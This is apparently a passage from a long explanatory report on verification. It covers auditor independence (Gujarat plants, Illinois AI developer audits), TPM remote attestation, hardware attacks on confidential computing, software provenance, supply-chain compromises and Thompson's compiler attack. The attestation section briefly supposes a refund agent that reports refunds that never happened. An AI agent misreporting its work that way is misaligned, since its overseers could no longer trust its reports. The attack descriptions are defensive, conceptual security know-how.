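Plants under the new system also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than that of plants under the old system (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). Most of the improvement was in water pollution, and it came from the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the limit hardly changed. This pattern is probably because the regulator used its severest penalties, such as cutting off a plant's electricity, mainly for extreme violations. The size of the effect is less certain than its direction, because a few very high readings at plants under the old system raised the estimate.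 Capping the top 1% of readings cuts it to 0.11.

### Which change deserves the credit

The experiment can't show whether auditors become honest just because their clients stop paying them. Duflo and colleagues made all the changes together and had too few plants to test each one separately. They also doubt that some of the changes would work alone. A plant could still shop for a lenient auditor if auditors were paid centrally but not assigned at random, and an auditor who received a higher fee without back-checks could keep the extra money or pass some of it back to the plant.

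The accuracy bonus has the best evidence of a separate effect because it began a year after the other changes. Reported pollution at plants under the new system had been drifting down, but it jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations, relative to the other plants, just as the bonus started. The researchers did not randomise who got the bonus, so attributing the jump to it assumes that nothing else changed for those plants at the same time. The evidence for the back-checks is weaker. Audit firms that had recently had a client back-checked reported more accurately at plants under the old system, but not at plants under the new one.

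In 2010, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems at once, and these firms reported higher pollution under the new one. This counts against the simpler explanation that the new system attracted more honest firms. It also counts against the idea that higher income alone made firms more careful, since the extra money would have been available for all their audits.

The results therefore support combining two reforms: removing the client's control over the auditor and checking the auditor's work. They give little support to a reform that only changes who pays the auditor. Even the combined reforms may weaken over time, because the back-checkers are verifiers too, and the researchers warn that they could eventually collude with the auditors.

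### AI developers and the Illinois audits

California and New York require the largest AI developers to publish plans for managing catastrophic risks from their models, but neither state requires outside auditors to check whether developers follow them. The law firm Cooley (2026) contrasts this self-reported compliance with SB 315, an Illinois law that Governor JB Pritzker signed in July 2026.

The audit requirement in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* applies to developers that build the most computationally intensive models and have annual revenues above $500 million. They must publish a safety framework and, with each new model, a summary of their own risk assessments. From 2028 they must also hire an independent auditor every year to report on whether they have substantially complied with these and related duties. The auditor can see all materials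 reasonably necessary for the job, including unredacted versions of what the developer publishes. Neither party may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee may not depend on the result.

The developer still chooses and pays the auditor, as plants did under Gujarat's old system, and the act doesn't provide for back-checks. An auditor may therefore be lenient in the hope of winning next year's contract. The developer also writes the framework that the auditor tests it against, although the act lists the topics the framework must cover. A developer could get a clean report by keeping every promise in a weak framework.

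Completeness will also be difficult to test. An auditor can trace each published risk assessment to its underlying records. But the auditor can't find an assessment that the developer ran and never mentioned without knowing which other records to ask for.

The developer may redact the report to protect trade secrets or security before sending it to state officials, who will normally see only the redacted version. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) notes that no state body has an explicit right to the full text.

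It is also unclear who will do the audits. In The Korea Times' *Illinois ordered an audit of AI developers. Who will do it?* (2026), James and Chase Malackowski write that accounting firms know how to audit a company against a stated framework but still have to build expertise in frontier models into their methods. Specialist AI testing labs have that expertise, but many have research ties to the developers. The Malackowskis founded an AI assurance company and would gain from a new auditing profession, but they are right that the law requires auditors to have "demonstrated competence" without creating a licence or professional body to establish who has it.

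## How a remote computer proves what software it runs

An auditor who doubts a bank balance can ask the bank, but a hospital about to send patient records to a rented server can't check with an outside party, because none keeps a record of the software the server is running. Asking the server itself doesn't help. An attacker who has taken it over also controls its replies, so a compromised server will report that it is healthy, just as a healthy one does. The ratio in the odds formula is therefore 1, and the reply gives no evidence that the server is healthy.

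Guttman, Herzog and colleagues write in *Attestation* (2008), a report from the American research organisation MITRE, that "one cannot simply ask a target about itself," because the aim is to find out whether the target deserves trust. Yet the evidence has to come from the server itself, because outsiders can't see inside it. Remote attestation therefore draws a trust boundary inside the server. A small protected part examines the rest of the server's software and signs the results.

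### The roles in RFC 9334

Engineers usually describe such systems using terms from *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues (2023), which the Internet Engineering Task Force published as RFC 9334. It calls the server in this example the attester and divides it into a "target environment", the software being checked, and an "attesting environment", which measures that software and signs the measurements. A verifier evaluates this evidence, and the hospital, as the relying party, acts on the verifier's conclusion.

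The verifier also needs two things that it can't take from the server. One is an endorsement, usually a certificate in which the chip's manufacturer states that a public key belongs to a genuine chip and that the matching private key never leaves it. Without an endorsement, an attacker could invent a key and sign any measurements with it. The other is a set of reference values, the measurements that approved software should produce, which typically come from whoever made the software. The verifier uses these to tell whether authentic measurements came from approved software.

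Software must not be able to alter the component that measures it or read the signing key, because it could then write its own report. Birkholz and colleagues allow this isolation to vary widely in strength. The attesting environment, which does the measuring, may be a dedicated chip or only a separate process under the same operating system. They say that in a device as simple as a Bluetooth speaker, the sturdy housing may be the only real isolation.

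Keys also need protection during manufacturing. If the manufacturer generates keys elsewhere and copies them onto the chips, a thief who intercepts a key can forge evidence for as long as verifiers accept that key. Generating the key inside the chip reduces this risk, but the manufacturer must still make sure it certifies the chip's public key and not an attacker's.

### One exchange, step by step

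Suppose the hospital's server contains a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security chip with a signing key and a set of registers. Other components have to send the TPM measurements because it does not inspect anything itself.

When the server starts, it first runs code from read-only memory, which an attacker cannot change by installing software. This code computes the hash of the bootloader, the program that loads the operating system, and sends the hash to the TPM before starting the bootloader. The bootloader then does the same for the kernel, the core of the operating system, and the kernel can do the same for the program that will handle the records. In this process, called measured boot, each layer measures the next one before starting it, so no layer has to measure itself.

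A malicious bootloader would want to erase the measurement that exposed it. The TPM prevents this by offering no command that writes a chosen value into these registers. Software can only update them by the rule

**new value = H(old value ‖ measurement)**

where H is a hash function and ‖ means joining two values end to end. The register returns to its starting value, here 0, only when the machine restarts, and then the measuring begins again.

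Let *b* be the hash of the genuine bootloader and *k* the hash of the genuine kernel. After a normal start, the register holds H(H(0 ‖ *b*) ‖ *k*). If an attacker has installed a different bootloader, with hash *b′*, the register already holds H(0 ‖ *b′*) by the time that bootloader runs. The bootloader can then submit any value *x*, but hiding the change requires an *x* for which H(H(0 ‖ *b′*) ‖ *x*) equals the normal result. That would mean finding two different inputs with the same hash, and nobody knows a practical way to do this for a modern hash function such as SHA-256. Submitting several values is impractical for the same reason.

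The verifier can now examine the server:

1. The verifier picks an unpredictable random number, called a nonce, and sends it to the server.
2. The TPM signs the register values together with the nonce. The signed statement is called a quote.
3. The server sends back the quote and an event log, an ordinary file that lists the measurements in order.
4. The verifier checks the signature, the manufacturer's certificate for the key, and the nonce. An attacker who saved a quote from before the break-in cannot reuse it, because it contains the wrong nonce.
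5. The verifier replays the log. It starts from 0, applies the update rule to each entry and compares the final value with the one in the quote.
6. The verifier compares the entries with its reference values. Its policy may demand one exact version of the kernel or accept any version on a list.
7. The verifier signs a result, and the hospital decides whether to send the records. Until it has an acceptable result, it treats the server as untrusted.

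The log needs no protection of its own, since deleting, altering or reordering an entry would make the replayed result differ from the value in the TPM. This lets the verifier check that the log is complete, which auditors find hard to do, but only for measurements that reached the TPM. A kernel that starts a program without measuring it leaves no gap in the log. The verifier therefore has to know that the kernel it has identified measures every program.

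The nonce shows that the TPM signed the quote recently. It doesn't show that the measurements are recent, because the server may have taken them when it last started. Birkholz and colleagues give a way to bound their age:

**age of measurement ≤ (time of appraisal − time nonce sent) + (time of signing − time of measurement)**

The verifier can time the attester's reply on its own clock, but it has to trust the attester about when the measurement was taken. If a server replies in two seconds but measured its kernel 40 days ago, the verifier gets a new signature on a 40-day-old measurement. Signed timestamps can replace nonces, but they need a trustworthy clock, which many protected environments lack. A third party can also send out a new identifier at regular intervals for attesters to include in their evidence, but an attacker who delays those identifiers can pass off old evidence as new.

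### Who carries the result

In what RFC 9334 calls the passport model, the server sends its evidence to the verifier, receives a signed result, and shows that result to the hospital and anyone else who asks. The hospital only has to recognise the verifier's signature and never sees the details of the server's configuration. However, the result can become outdated while the server holds it, much as a login token can. A server can also withhold an unfavourable result and keep showing an earlier one until it expires.

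The background-check model works like an employer contacting an applicant's university. The server gives its evidence to the hospital, which forwards it to a verifier and gets the result back directly. The server can't withhold the result, and the hospital can ask for a new one before each transfer. But the hospital must be able to reach the verifier every time, and evidence that may contain sensitive details passes through its systems. The two arrangements can also be combined if the hospital returns the result to the server for use elsewhere.

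Either way, the hospital has to trust the verifier. For more assurance, the hospital can first require the verifier to attest to its own software. Anyone who can edit the verifier's policy or reference values can get a bad server approved without changing the server itself.

### How much the verifier should learn

A verifier wants to know everything about a machine, but the machine's owner usually wants to reveal as little as possible. The five principles that Guttman and colleagues proposed for attestation systems reflect this conflict. Information should be fresh, reflecting the running system as well as the files on its disk. It should also be comprehensive, so measuring tools need access to the machine's full internal state. But the machine should be able to control which measurements go to whom, because a complete report could expose private data or reveal an unpatched flaw to an attacker.

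Under the remaining principles, each attestation should have an explicit meaning and identify its target, so that a verifier can combine several reports about one machine. The mechanism should also supply evidence that its own reports are reliable. Guttman and colleagues accept that some systems cannot satisfy all five principles.

They give the example of an internet provider that wants to keep infected computers off its network. The customer doesn't want to show the provider everything on his computer, but he may already trust an antivirus company with that information. As a compromise, the company can examine the detailed evidence and send the provider a signed statement that the computer is safe. The provider accepts the statement because it trusts the company's judgment.

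### What a valid quote leaves open

Attestation identifies software without evaluating it. If the approved kernel has an undiscovered flaw, every server that runs it will still pass attestation. A signed build record can tie a hash to particular source code, but someone has to decide whether that code is good. The airline's refund agent could run on a server that passes attestation and still report refunds that never happened.

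The software can also change after it is measured, which again leaves a gap between time of check and time of use. *TPM-Attest* (2026), a design for detecting cheats in Linux games, uses a tool that measures files when the computer opens or runs them. Injecting code into a game's memory after it has started doesn't change those measurements, and the design explicitly excludes such attacks from its scope. Guttman and colleagues suggest repeating attestations often, since a verifier may be able to trust a machine for the next 15 minutes but not for a day. Repetition helps only if each new measurement covers the running software.

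An attacker can corrupt software without injecting anything into it. In a Rowhammer attack, a program accesses some memory cells so often that it flips bits in neighbouring cells, which may hold other software's data or code. *Towards Remote Attestation of Microarchitectural Attacks* (2026) points out that existing protocols miss such attacks because they measure only the state of the software. Its prototype, HammerWatch, adds the hardware's reports of memory errors to the evidence.

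Valid evidence may also come from a different machine than the one receiving the client's data. Attested TLS adds attestation to TLS, the protocol that encrypts most web connections. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) describes research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden on attacks that divert such a connection. The client verifies a legitimate server but encrypts its data to a malicious one. The researchers tried seven ways of binding the evidence to the connection, and none prevented this. The affected systems included the one Meta uses for private processing in WhatsApp.

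### When the claimant owns the machine

A TPM was not designed to hide the contents of memory from someone who opens the computer's case. The computer's owner can do that, and sometimes the owner is the one attestation is meant to guard against, such as a player who cheats at a game or a cloud provider whose customers don't want to trust it.

Confidential computing is meant to protect the hospital from its provider. The processor isolates a program or a whole virtual machine from everything else on the server, including the provider's operating system, and encrypts its memory. It also produces signed attestation reports. Intel's versions are SGX and TDX, and AMD's is SEV-SNP.

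Earlier versions of SGX for personal computers had stronger memory protection. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) reports that Intel weakened this protection so that servers could encrypt up to 1 terabyte of memory instead of 512 megabytes. In the server versions, the same data at the same address always produces the same encrypted text, so someone watching the memory traffic can recognise repeated values. The processor also can't tell whether encrypted data is current or an old copy.

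Three attacks in 2025 exploited weaknesses in this encryption by placing a small circuit board, called an interposer, between the processor and the memory:

- **Battering RAM** used a board that cost less than 50 euros and worked on both Intel and AMD servers, according to KU Leuven, whose researchers developed it with the University of Birmingham. It let them read and change memory that SGX was supposed to protect.
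- **WireTap** used second-hand electronics costing less than $1,000 to extract the key that signs SGX attestations, as SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security* reports.
- **TEE.fail** extended this approach to DDR5, the newer type of memory in current servers, also for less than $1,000. Earlier work had put the cost of such equipment at around $170,000.

In TEE.fail, Chuang and colleagues took attestation keys from Intel machines that Intel's own system rated fully up to date. Stealing such a key does more damage than stealing the data on one server, because the thief can sign false reports for software running on any computer, even one with no protection. The researchers also presented an Nvidia attestation from a different computer as their own to pass Nvidia's check while running AI workloads unprotected.

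Intel and AMD replied that these products do not promise to stop physical attacks. After the first two attacks, Intel (2025) said that it would not list them as vulnerabilities in the public CVE catalogue, and that relying parties should understand how well the platforms they trust are physically protected. It kept to that position in its *TEE.fail* announcement (2025). AMD said in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it plans no mitigations.

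The replies are consistent with the companies' technical documents, but many customers use the products differently. Chuang and colleagues found blockchain networks that let anyone, anywhere, join with a machine that passes attestation. The operator of such a machine is the one making the claim, may profit from cheating, and has the physical access an attack requires.

Intel can revoke a stolen key only if it learns of the theft. It did revoke the key behind a bot that the researchers had built to produce fake attestations. Intel told verifiers to download a revocation list issued after November 9, 2025, and warned that the checking tool supplied with the bot still used an old list and would keep accepting the fakes.

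### The position in 2026

According to Chuang and colleagues, the underlying weakness is in the processor's encryption hardware, and Intel has indicated that a microcode update can't fix it. Tom's Hardware's *Intel to phase out SGX after Xeon Diamond Rapids* reports that Intel plans to phase out SGX in favour of TDX, but TEE.fail defeated TDX as well.

In September 2026, De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues published *DDRop*, an attack that uses $159 worth of parts. The attacker must control the server's software and have brief physical access to install a board. The board then drops selected writes to memory, so the processor continues with old data. On TDX, the researchers started their own virtual machine and replaced the record of what it had booted with that of a legitimate one. Intel's trusted software then put a genuine signature on the false record, so the attacker doesn't need to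 steal a key. Intel's optional stronger memory protection, which helps against Battering RAM, does not prevent this forgery.

Since new hardware is not expected soon, the main response has been to check who runs a machine as well as what software it runs. In *TEE Anchor*, Sakurai (2026) proposes that organisations sign certificates listing the unique identifiers of their own processors. A verifier then checks that the identifier in the attestation evidence appears in the certificate. This check adds about five milliseconds on Intel machines. Intel and AMD have similar schemes for their own products. Birkholz and colleagues had already noted in 2023 that owners might want to endorse only devices on their own premises.

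Such a certificate stops an outsider from passing off their own machine as part of a guarded data centre. It does not protect against attackers who can physically reach the organisation's machines. De Meulemeester and colleagues list several people who might, including technicians, contractors and anyone who handles the hardware before delivery. A hospital that chose confidential computing to avoid trusting its cloud provider would still have to trust the provider's physical security.

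XCA's *Mior* (2026) describes an attack on AMD's SEV-SNP that works entirely through software, without physical access to the machine. The attack misdirects data inside the processor during start-up, which leaves critical memory protections switched off. Whoever controls the provider's software can then read protected memory or forge valid attestation reports, even on a machine that is in the provider's data centre and has a valid certificate of ownership.

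## How software builds are verified

Remote attestation can give the hospital the hash of the records program on its rented server, but the hash does not show what the program does. Suppose the supplier publishes the program's source code, and the hospital's experts read it and find nothing wrong. The server runs a binary, a file of machine instructions that a compiler made from source code, and the hospital has only the supplier's word that this was the source the experts read.

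Verifying a software build means testing the claim that a given binary was built from a given source. Reading the binary is slow and difficult, and most people never try. Levsen (2026) observed in *reproduce.debian.net*, a talk to developers, that most people install ready-made binaries and that nobody, not even the people who build them, really knows how these correspond to the source.

### What the signature missed at SolarWinds

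A publisher's signature shows that someone with the publisher's key signed the file and that nobody has changed it since, but it doesn't show how the file was made.

SolarWinds, an American company, sells Orion, a program for managing computer networks. According to the company's timeline, attackers had broken into its systems by September 2019, and that autumn they tested whether they could insert code into Orion. In February 2020 they installed malware called SUNSPOT on the system that built Orion. The US government later linked the attackers to Russia's foreign intelligence service. A January 2021 analysis by the security company CrowdStrike found that SUNSPOT checked every second whether an Orion build had started. When one had, it replaced a source file with a version containing a backdoor, and it restored the original when the build ended. Before replacing the file, it checked that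 the original's hash matched an expected value, because replacing a file that the developers had since edited might have caused an error and drawn attention.

SolarWinds then signed the result as usual. It estimated that fewer than 18,000 customers had installed an affected version before FireEye, a security company that was also a victim, exposed the attack in December 2020. The customers' computers had verified the signature correctly. A reviewer reading the stored source would also have missed the backdoor, because it was in the source only during compilation.

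### What a provenance record contains

Provenance is a signed record of how, where and from what source someone built a piece of software. The service that ran the build normally signs it, so the evidence no longer comes only from the publisher. The main specification is SLSA, short for Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts, whose current version is 1.2. For the hospital's program, a record in its format would include:

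- the name and hash of the finished file
- the identity of the build platform
- the type of build, which determines how to interpret the other entries
- the external parameters, meaning whatever the person who started the build could choose, such as the source repository and the release to build
- the dependencies the platform fetched, such as the exact version of the source, the libraries and the compiler

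VirtusLab's *Build Provenance and Attestations* warns that a verifier must compare the external parameters with their expected values rather than trust them just because they appear in a signed record. An attacker can copy the supplier's source, add a backdoor and ask the same platform to build it. The platform will then sign an accurate record that names the attacker's repository.

SLSA's *Build* requirements come in levels. Level 0 has none, and each later level adds to the one before.

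| Level | What it requires | What it guards against |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A record of how the package was built, which need not be signed | Mistakes, such as building from the wrong version |
| 2 | A hosted build platform that generates and signs the record | Tampering after the build |
| 3 | A platform that isolates builds from each other and keeps the signing key away from the build steps | Tampering during the build |

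Level 3 protects the key because a build platform runs a lot of code that its operator has never read. The supplier chooses the build steps, which may download libraries with their own scripts. If any of this code could read the signing key, it could sign a record naming any source. The platform therefore needs a trust boundary between the environment that runs the build steps and the "control plane" that writes and signs the record. A TPM keeps its key from the software it reports on for the same reason.

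SLSA Level 3 requires the control plane to generate or verify every field in the build record, with a few exceptions, such as the hash of the output, which the build steps may supply themselves. This exception helps an attacker less than it seems to, because a build step could download a finished binary from elsewhere and output that, and a hash computed by the control plane would not reveal this. Someone has to read the build instructions that the record points to in order to rule it out.

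The list of dependencies may also be incomplete. SLSA requires only a "best effort" to make it complete, even at Level 3, so a verifier cannot assume that the build used only the libraries on the list.

### A consumer's check, step by step

SLSA's *Build* guidance for verifiers begins with some preparation. The hospital lists the build platforms it recognises, their public keys and the highest level at which it trusts each one. A platform may advertise Level 3 and still appear on the hospital's list at Level 2. When a new version of the records program arrives, the hospital checks it as follows:

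1. It verifies the signature on the record, using the keys on its list.
2. It computes the hash of the file it downloaded and compares it with the hash in the record. Without this step, an attacker could attach a genuine record for one file to another.
3. It confirms that the record is in the format it expects.
4. It looks up the platform and finds the level at which it trusts it.
5. It compares the source repository, the type of build and the external parameters with the values it expects for this program. It should reject the file if the record contains a parameter it does not recognise.
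6. If it wishes, it repeats the process for the program's dependencies.

The hospital needs expected values for the fifth step. It can take them from the first version it receives and raise an alarm if a later record differs, but this doesn't protect it against a bad first version. Alternatively, the supplier can declare the values. A thief who can edit the declaration can change what the check accepts, so SLSA suggests requiring two people to approve changes to it. The Go programming language avoids the problem by using the address of a package's source repository as the package's name.

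A package registry, the service from which developers download packages, can run the same check when someone uploads a package. This protects every user, including those who don't check packages themselves. It does not protect them if an attacker takes over the registry, which is a reason for the hospital to check again.

SLSA's guidance assumes an attacker who can start builds and publish packages but cannot write to the source repository and has no inside access to trusted systems. Level 3 also does not cover a compromise of the build platform. How much Level 3 would have helped against SUNSPOT therefore depends on where the malware was. A platform that creates a new environment for each build would have discarded malware left behind by an earlier one. Attackers in control of the platform could have obtained a valid record that named SolarWinds' clean repository.

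Someone also has to confirm that a platform meets Level 3. In SLSA's example for a small software team, the people who set up the platform test it every year and certify it themselves. The hospital is then again relying on a claim judged only by the people who made it, this time a claim about the platform.

### Rebuilding the software and comparing hashes

Another way to test the claim is to repeat the build. Levsen gives the standard definition: a build is reproducible if any party with the same source, build environment and instructions can recreate the specified files bit for bit. Several parties can then build the program on their own machines and compare hashes. If a backdoor was introduced on one machine, that machine's hash will differ from the others.

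Comparing Orion with a second build from the same source would have exposed SUNSPOT, provided that the build was reproducible and the second one ran on a machine the attackers did not control. Orion's source was not public, so SolarWinds would have had to arrange the second build. After the attack, the company redesigned its process to build software in parallel in separate environments and compare the results.

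Most builds are not reproducible until someone works on them, most often because compilers and packaging tools copy timestamps and the names of the build folders into the finished files. Developers can fix the timestamps by using the date of the last change to the source instead of the current time. They also have to record which versions of the compiler and libraries they used. Debian, a volunteer-maintained version of the Linux operating system, stores these details in a file for each build, and rebuilders use it to recreate the original environment.

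In May 2026, by Levsen's figures, rebuilders could reproduce 95.6% of the packages in Debian's current release for standard PC processors and 97.2% of those in the next one. They could reproduce only 82.7% of security updates to the current release, but that set is much smaller, and 15 source packages in it failed. Debian's release team now blocks new packages from the next release if rebuilders cannot reproduce them, and also blocks updates that lose reproducibility (Gevers, 2026, *Re: bits from the release team*), though packages can get exemptions.

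Debian also runs a stress test that varies build conditions. Reproducible Builds, the project behind this work, lists 95.4% of the next release as passing it. Gevers considers the ordinary rebuild more important to users because it checks the binaries they actually install.

Reproducibility varies widely elsewhere. It reached 93% in 2024 in a study of Nix, another large software collection, included in the June report by Reproducible Builds (2026). The same report gives a figure of two-thirds for IzzyOnDroid, a collection of Android apps. Rates are far lower for Python packages. *No Snake Oil*, summarised in the July report by Reproducible Builds (2026), covers 12,180 popular releases. One automatic rebuilding tool matched the published file exactly in 15.4% of its rebuilds, and another did so in 19.1%. Many of the differences were harmless. Using a set of rules to ignore these, the researchers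 could accept 60.2% and 78.9% respectively of the rebuilds that used equivalent source. A user who accepts such a match has to trust that the rules ignore only harmless differences.

Builds can also stop being reproducible over time. Another study in the July report tried to rebuild 18,904 versions of Android apps that the app store F-Droid had already reproduced. It built 83% of them, and 94% of those came out identical, so about 78% of the original set still passed. Most of the failed builds depended on software that was no longer available. A hospital that waits until it suspects an attack to check a build may find that nobody can repeat it.

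A mismatch protects users only if it stops an installation. The June report describes a demonstration for Debian in which the installer requests a signed confirmation from two independent rebuilders and rejects any package that lacks one. This check needs rebuilders run by different people. Levsen, who helps to run Debian's main service, asked the audience, "do you really want to put all your trust in me???" and invited them to set up their own rebuilders.

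### The XZ backdoor

XZ Utils is a set of file compression programs included in many Linux systems. A contributor using the name Jia Tan spent about two years gaining the trust of its maintainer and became a maintainer too. In February and March 2024, Jia Tan released two versions with a backdoor. On some systems, the program that handles remote logins loads XZ's code. The backdoor let anyone with a particular secret key run commands on those systems.

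Jia Tan put the backdoor's harmful code in the public repository, disguised as compressed test files. The script that extracted this code and added it to the program was only in the release archives, the packaged copies of the source from which Debian and others build. These archives normally contain some generated files that the repository lacks, so an extra script did not stand out. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, found the backdoor in late March after noticing that logins on a test machine were taking about half a second too long. By then the backdoor had reached test versions of several Linux systems but few stable ones.

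Jia Tan was entitled to make releases, so a valid signature on the archive would not have exposed the backdoor. Reproducible builds would not have caught it either, because Debian's rebuilders start from the same archive as Debian and would have run the same script and produced the same infected file. Provenance for Debian's package would have accurately named the archive as its source, but that would not have revealed the backdoor.

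Provenance for the archive itself could have made the attack harder. If Debian had required a record showing that a hosted platform had built the archive from the public repository, Jia Tan would have had to put the script, or a build step that created it, in the repository, where other people could see it. As a maintainer, Jia Tan had permission to do that, and other people might not have noticed.

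Comparing the archive with the repository would have revealed the extra script directly. The difficulty is finding the right version of the repository and then telling the script apart from legitimate differences. *VCAligner*, a paper in the July report, tested a way to find the right version, using 2,984 Python packages. Matching by version label worked for 85% of them, but auditors would have had to search more than 10.3 million recorded changes to match the rest. Matching by the files' contents reduced this to under 65,000. None of these methods would have shown that the test files in the repository were harmful, because someone had to inspect the files to find that out.

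### Malicious packages with valid provenance

The largest attacks of 2025 on npm, the main registry for JavaScript packages, relied on stolen access. In September, an attacker tricked one developer with a fake email from npm and published malicious versions of 18 packages, which together had more than two billion downloads a week. Days later, a worm called Shai-Hulud searched infected computers for publishing credentials and used them to infect more packages, eventually over 500. A thief with stolen credentials can upload a package from any computer, but that package will have no provenance naming the project's own repository and build platform, so users who required such provenance would have rejected it. Most users had no reason to require it because npm accepts packages without it.

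In 2026, attackers began to publish through the projects' own build systems, and the malicious packages came with valid provenance. On May 11 they published 84 malicious files across 42 packages from TanStack, a widely used collection of tools for building websites. SLSA (2026) explains how:

1. TanStack had an automated job that ran code from outsiders' proposed changes with the repository's own privileges. The attacker proposed a change, and the job ran the attacker's code.
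2. That code put malicious files in a cache, a store of downloaded files that later builds reuse to save time.
3. When TanStack's release job next ran, it loaded the files. They searched the memory of the process running the build, found the temporary token that identified the job to npm, and used it to publish the attacker's packages.

The resulting records correctly named the build platform, the TanStack repository and the release job, so a check for the expected source and platform would have passed.

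Kurmi (2026), of the security company StepSecurity, reported on the day that the packages carried valid Level 3 provenance. SLSA's maintainers disagree and classify npm's built-in provenance as Level 2, because Level 3 does not allow one build to poison another's cache or build steps to reach the signing credentials. They have an interest in defending their standard, but its text supports them on both points. Their classification is little help to a user who saw "Level 3" and believed it, so the verifier should keep its own list of the level each platform deserves.

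SLSA's maintainers say a platform that met Level 3 would have blocked this route. To reach that level on GitHub, which TanStack used, developers currently have to run their builds through a shared workflow that they did not write. Users then have to trust whoever controls the workflow, who could still do a lot of damage.

Independent rebuilders would not have shared TanStack's poisoned cache, so with a reproducible build, their file would have differed from the published one. A simpler warning sign was that both jobs that published malicious packages ended with the status "failure", because a test failed after the token had been stolen. An alarm for packages published by failed jobs could have caught the attack within minutes, but standard provenance checkers do not check a job's status.

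Level 3 would have helped less in the June 1 attack on Red Hat, a large Linux company. According to Unit 42, the security research group at Palo Alto Networks, the attacker used an employee's GitHub account to change several repositories without code review. The attacker then started the official build process, which published at least 32 malicious packages with valid provenance. Isolating one build from another would not have stopped the changes, because they came from an account with permission to make them. Version 1.2 of SLSA added a separate "Source Track", which records whether a change went through the required review. Users who also required that evidence could have rejected the packages.

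In August, attackers published ten malicious versions of a code generator, all with valid provenance, according to Socket's *OpenAPI React Query Codegen Compromised in Mini Shai-Hulud npm Supply Chain Attack* (2026). In September, the security company CloudSEK linked a campaign called GHAPPIER to another such package, according to Mascellino's *Attackers Abuse npm Trusted Publishing in GHAPPIER Campaign* (2026). The ChainDrop worm, also in August, was larger than either. Muncaster's *ChainDrop Worm Hits 400 npm Packages with Two Billion Monthly Installs* (2026) counts over 400 infected packages. TechRadar's *New ChainDrop worm poisons over 1,300 npm packages* gives a higher count from the security company Aikido and reports that the attackers had taken over GitHub accounts tied to popular packages.

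Valid provenance is strong evidence that a package came from a particular project's build system, and it still stops an impostor who has no access to that system. It is much weaker evidence that the package is safe, because an attacker inside the build system gets the same record as the project's developers.

### Thompson's compiler

*Attestable Build Chain*, a paper by Muto and Suzaki in the June report, points out that a rebuild cannot confirm that the original build used the intended tools, and may reproduce a compromised build without detecting the problem. The worst case is a compromised compiler. If every rebuilder uses the same one, they will all get the same infected binary, so their hashes will match.

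Ken Thompson, a co-creator of the Unix operating system, showed in his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust* that a malicious compiler need not leave any trace in source code. The idea came from an earlier Air Force study of another system's security. Most compilers are written in the language they compile, so developers build each new version with the existing one. Thompson's attack exploits this in three stages.

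First, the attacker changes the compiler's source so that the compiler recognises the login program's source and inserts a backdoor, such as a password that always works. The backdoor does not appear in the login program's source, but the change is still visible in the compiler's source. The attacker therefore adds a second change, which makes the compiler recognise its own source and insert both changes into the new compiler. Finally, the attacker compiles this source once, keeps the resulting binary and deletes both changes from the source. Whenever somebody uses the infected binary to compile the clean source, it inserts both changes into the new compiler.

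Thompson concluded that nobody can fully trust code they did not write entirely themselves. Checking a compiler's provenance leaves the same doubt about the compiler that built it. SLSA's guidance on checking dependencies acknowledges that a verifier has to stop somewhere, and gives "the compiler's compiler's compiler's … compiler" as an example.

### Diverse double-compiling

In a 2005 paper, David A. Wheeler described a method for detecting Thompson's attack. He formally proved that the method works in his 2009 dissertation, *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*. It uses a second compiler, preferably one with a separate history.

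Let *s* be the source of the suspect compiler, *c* its binary and *t* the second compiler. Write C(*x*, *s*) for the file that compiler *x* produces from source *s*. In the simplest case, where the suspect compiler was built by an earlier copy of itself, the test is:

1. Compile the source with the suspect binary and confirm that it reproduces itself, so that **C(*c*, *s*) = *c***. Thompson's compiler passes this step. The step only establishes that a later comparison will be meaningful.
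2. Compile the source with the second compiler: ***d₁* = C(*t*, *s*)**.
3. Use the result to compile the source again: ***d₂* = C(*d₁*, *s*)**.
4. Compare *d₂* with *c*, bit for bit.

The file *d₁* will usually differ from *c* even if nobody has tampered with anything, because two compilers rarely translate a program into the same machine instructions. But *d₁* and an untampered *c* are both translations of *s*, so they should behave the same way and produce the same output when they compile the same source. An untampered *c* is therefore identical to *d₂*.

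Now suppose *c* contains Thompson's changes. The second compiler does not treat *s* specially, so it compiles *s* into a clean *d₁*, which then compiles *s* into a clean *d₂*. The comparison fails because *c* contains instructions that do not come from the source.

A match is only as good as several assumptions:

- The second compiler translates *s* correctly and does not contain the same hidden changes. It may be slow, have bugs that *s* does not trigger, or even insert backdoors into other programs.
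- The suspect compiler is deterministic, so that the same source and settings always give the same file. Random choices or timestamps would cause a mismatch with no attack.
- The tester has the exact source and settings behind *c*, and the source does not depend on details that the language leaves each compiler to decide.
- The computer that runs the test, including the operating system and the program that compares the files, does not falsify the result.

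A mismatch calls for investigation before anyone alleges an attack. When Wheeler first tried the method on a small C compiler, the files differed because of ordinary bugs in that compiler, and they matched once those bugs were dealt with. Wheeler later applied the method to GCC, one of the most widely used compilers. He also applied it to a deliberately corrupted Lisp compiler, where it exposed the corruption.

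A match shows that the binary corresponds to the source. The source may still contain a visible backdoor, so somebody has to read it, and a modern compiler can have millions of lines. The method also leaves the second compiler unverified, but it still helps because an attacker would have to infect both compilers in compatible ways, and the tester can choose the second one after the attack. A compiler older than the suspect one is a good choice, since its developers could hardly have planned to recognise source that did not exist yet. The tester can also repeat the test with a third compiler, which an attacker would need to have infected too.

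Other developers have tried to shrink the part that nobody has checked. In 2023, developers of GNU Guix, another version of Linux, showed that they could build its software from a 357-byte program, which a person can read in full. That program builds a slightly more capable one, and so on through a series of simple compilers up to GCC. Anyone relying on the build must still trust the existing Linux kernel and the processor it runs on.

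## How public logs expose false certificates

When the hospital downloads the records program, its browser has to distinguish the supplier's website from an impostor's. It does this by checking the site's certificate, a statement signed by an organisation called a certificate authority that a particular public key belongs to a particular domain name. The site also shows that it holds the matching private key.

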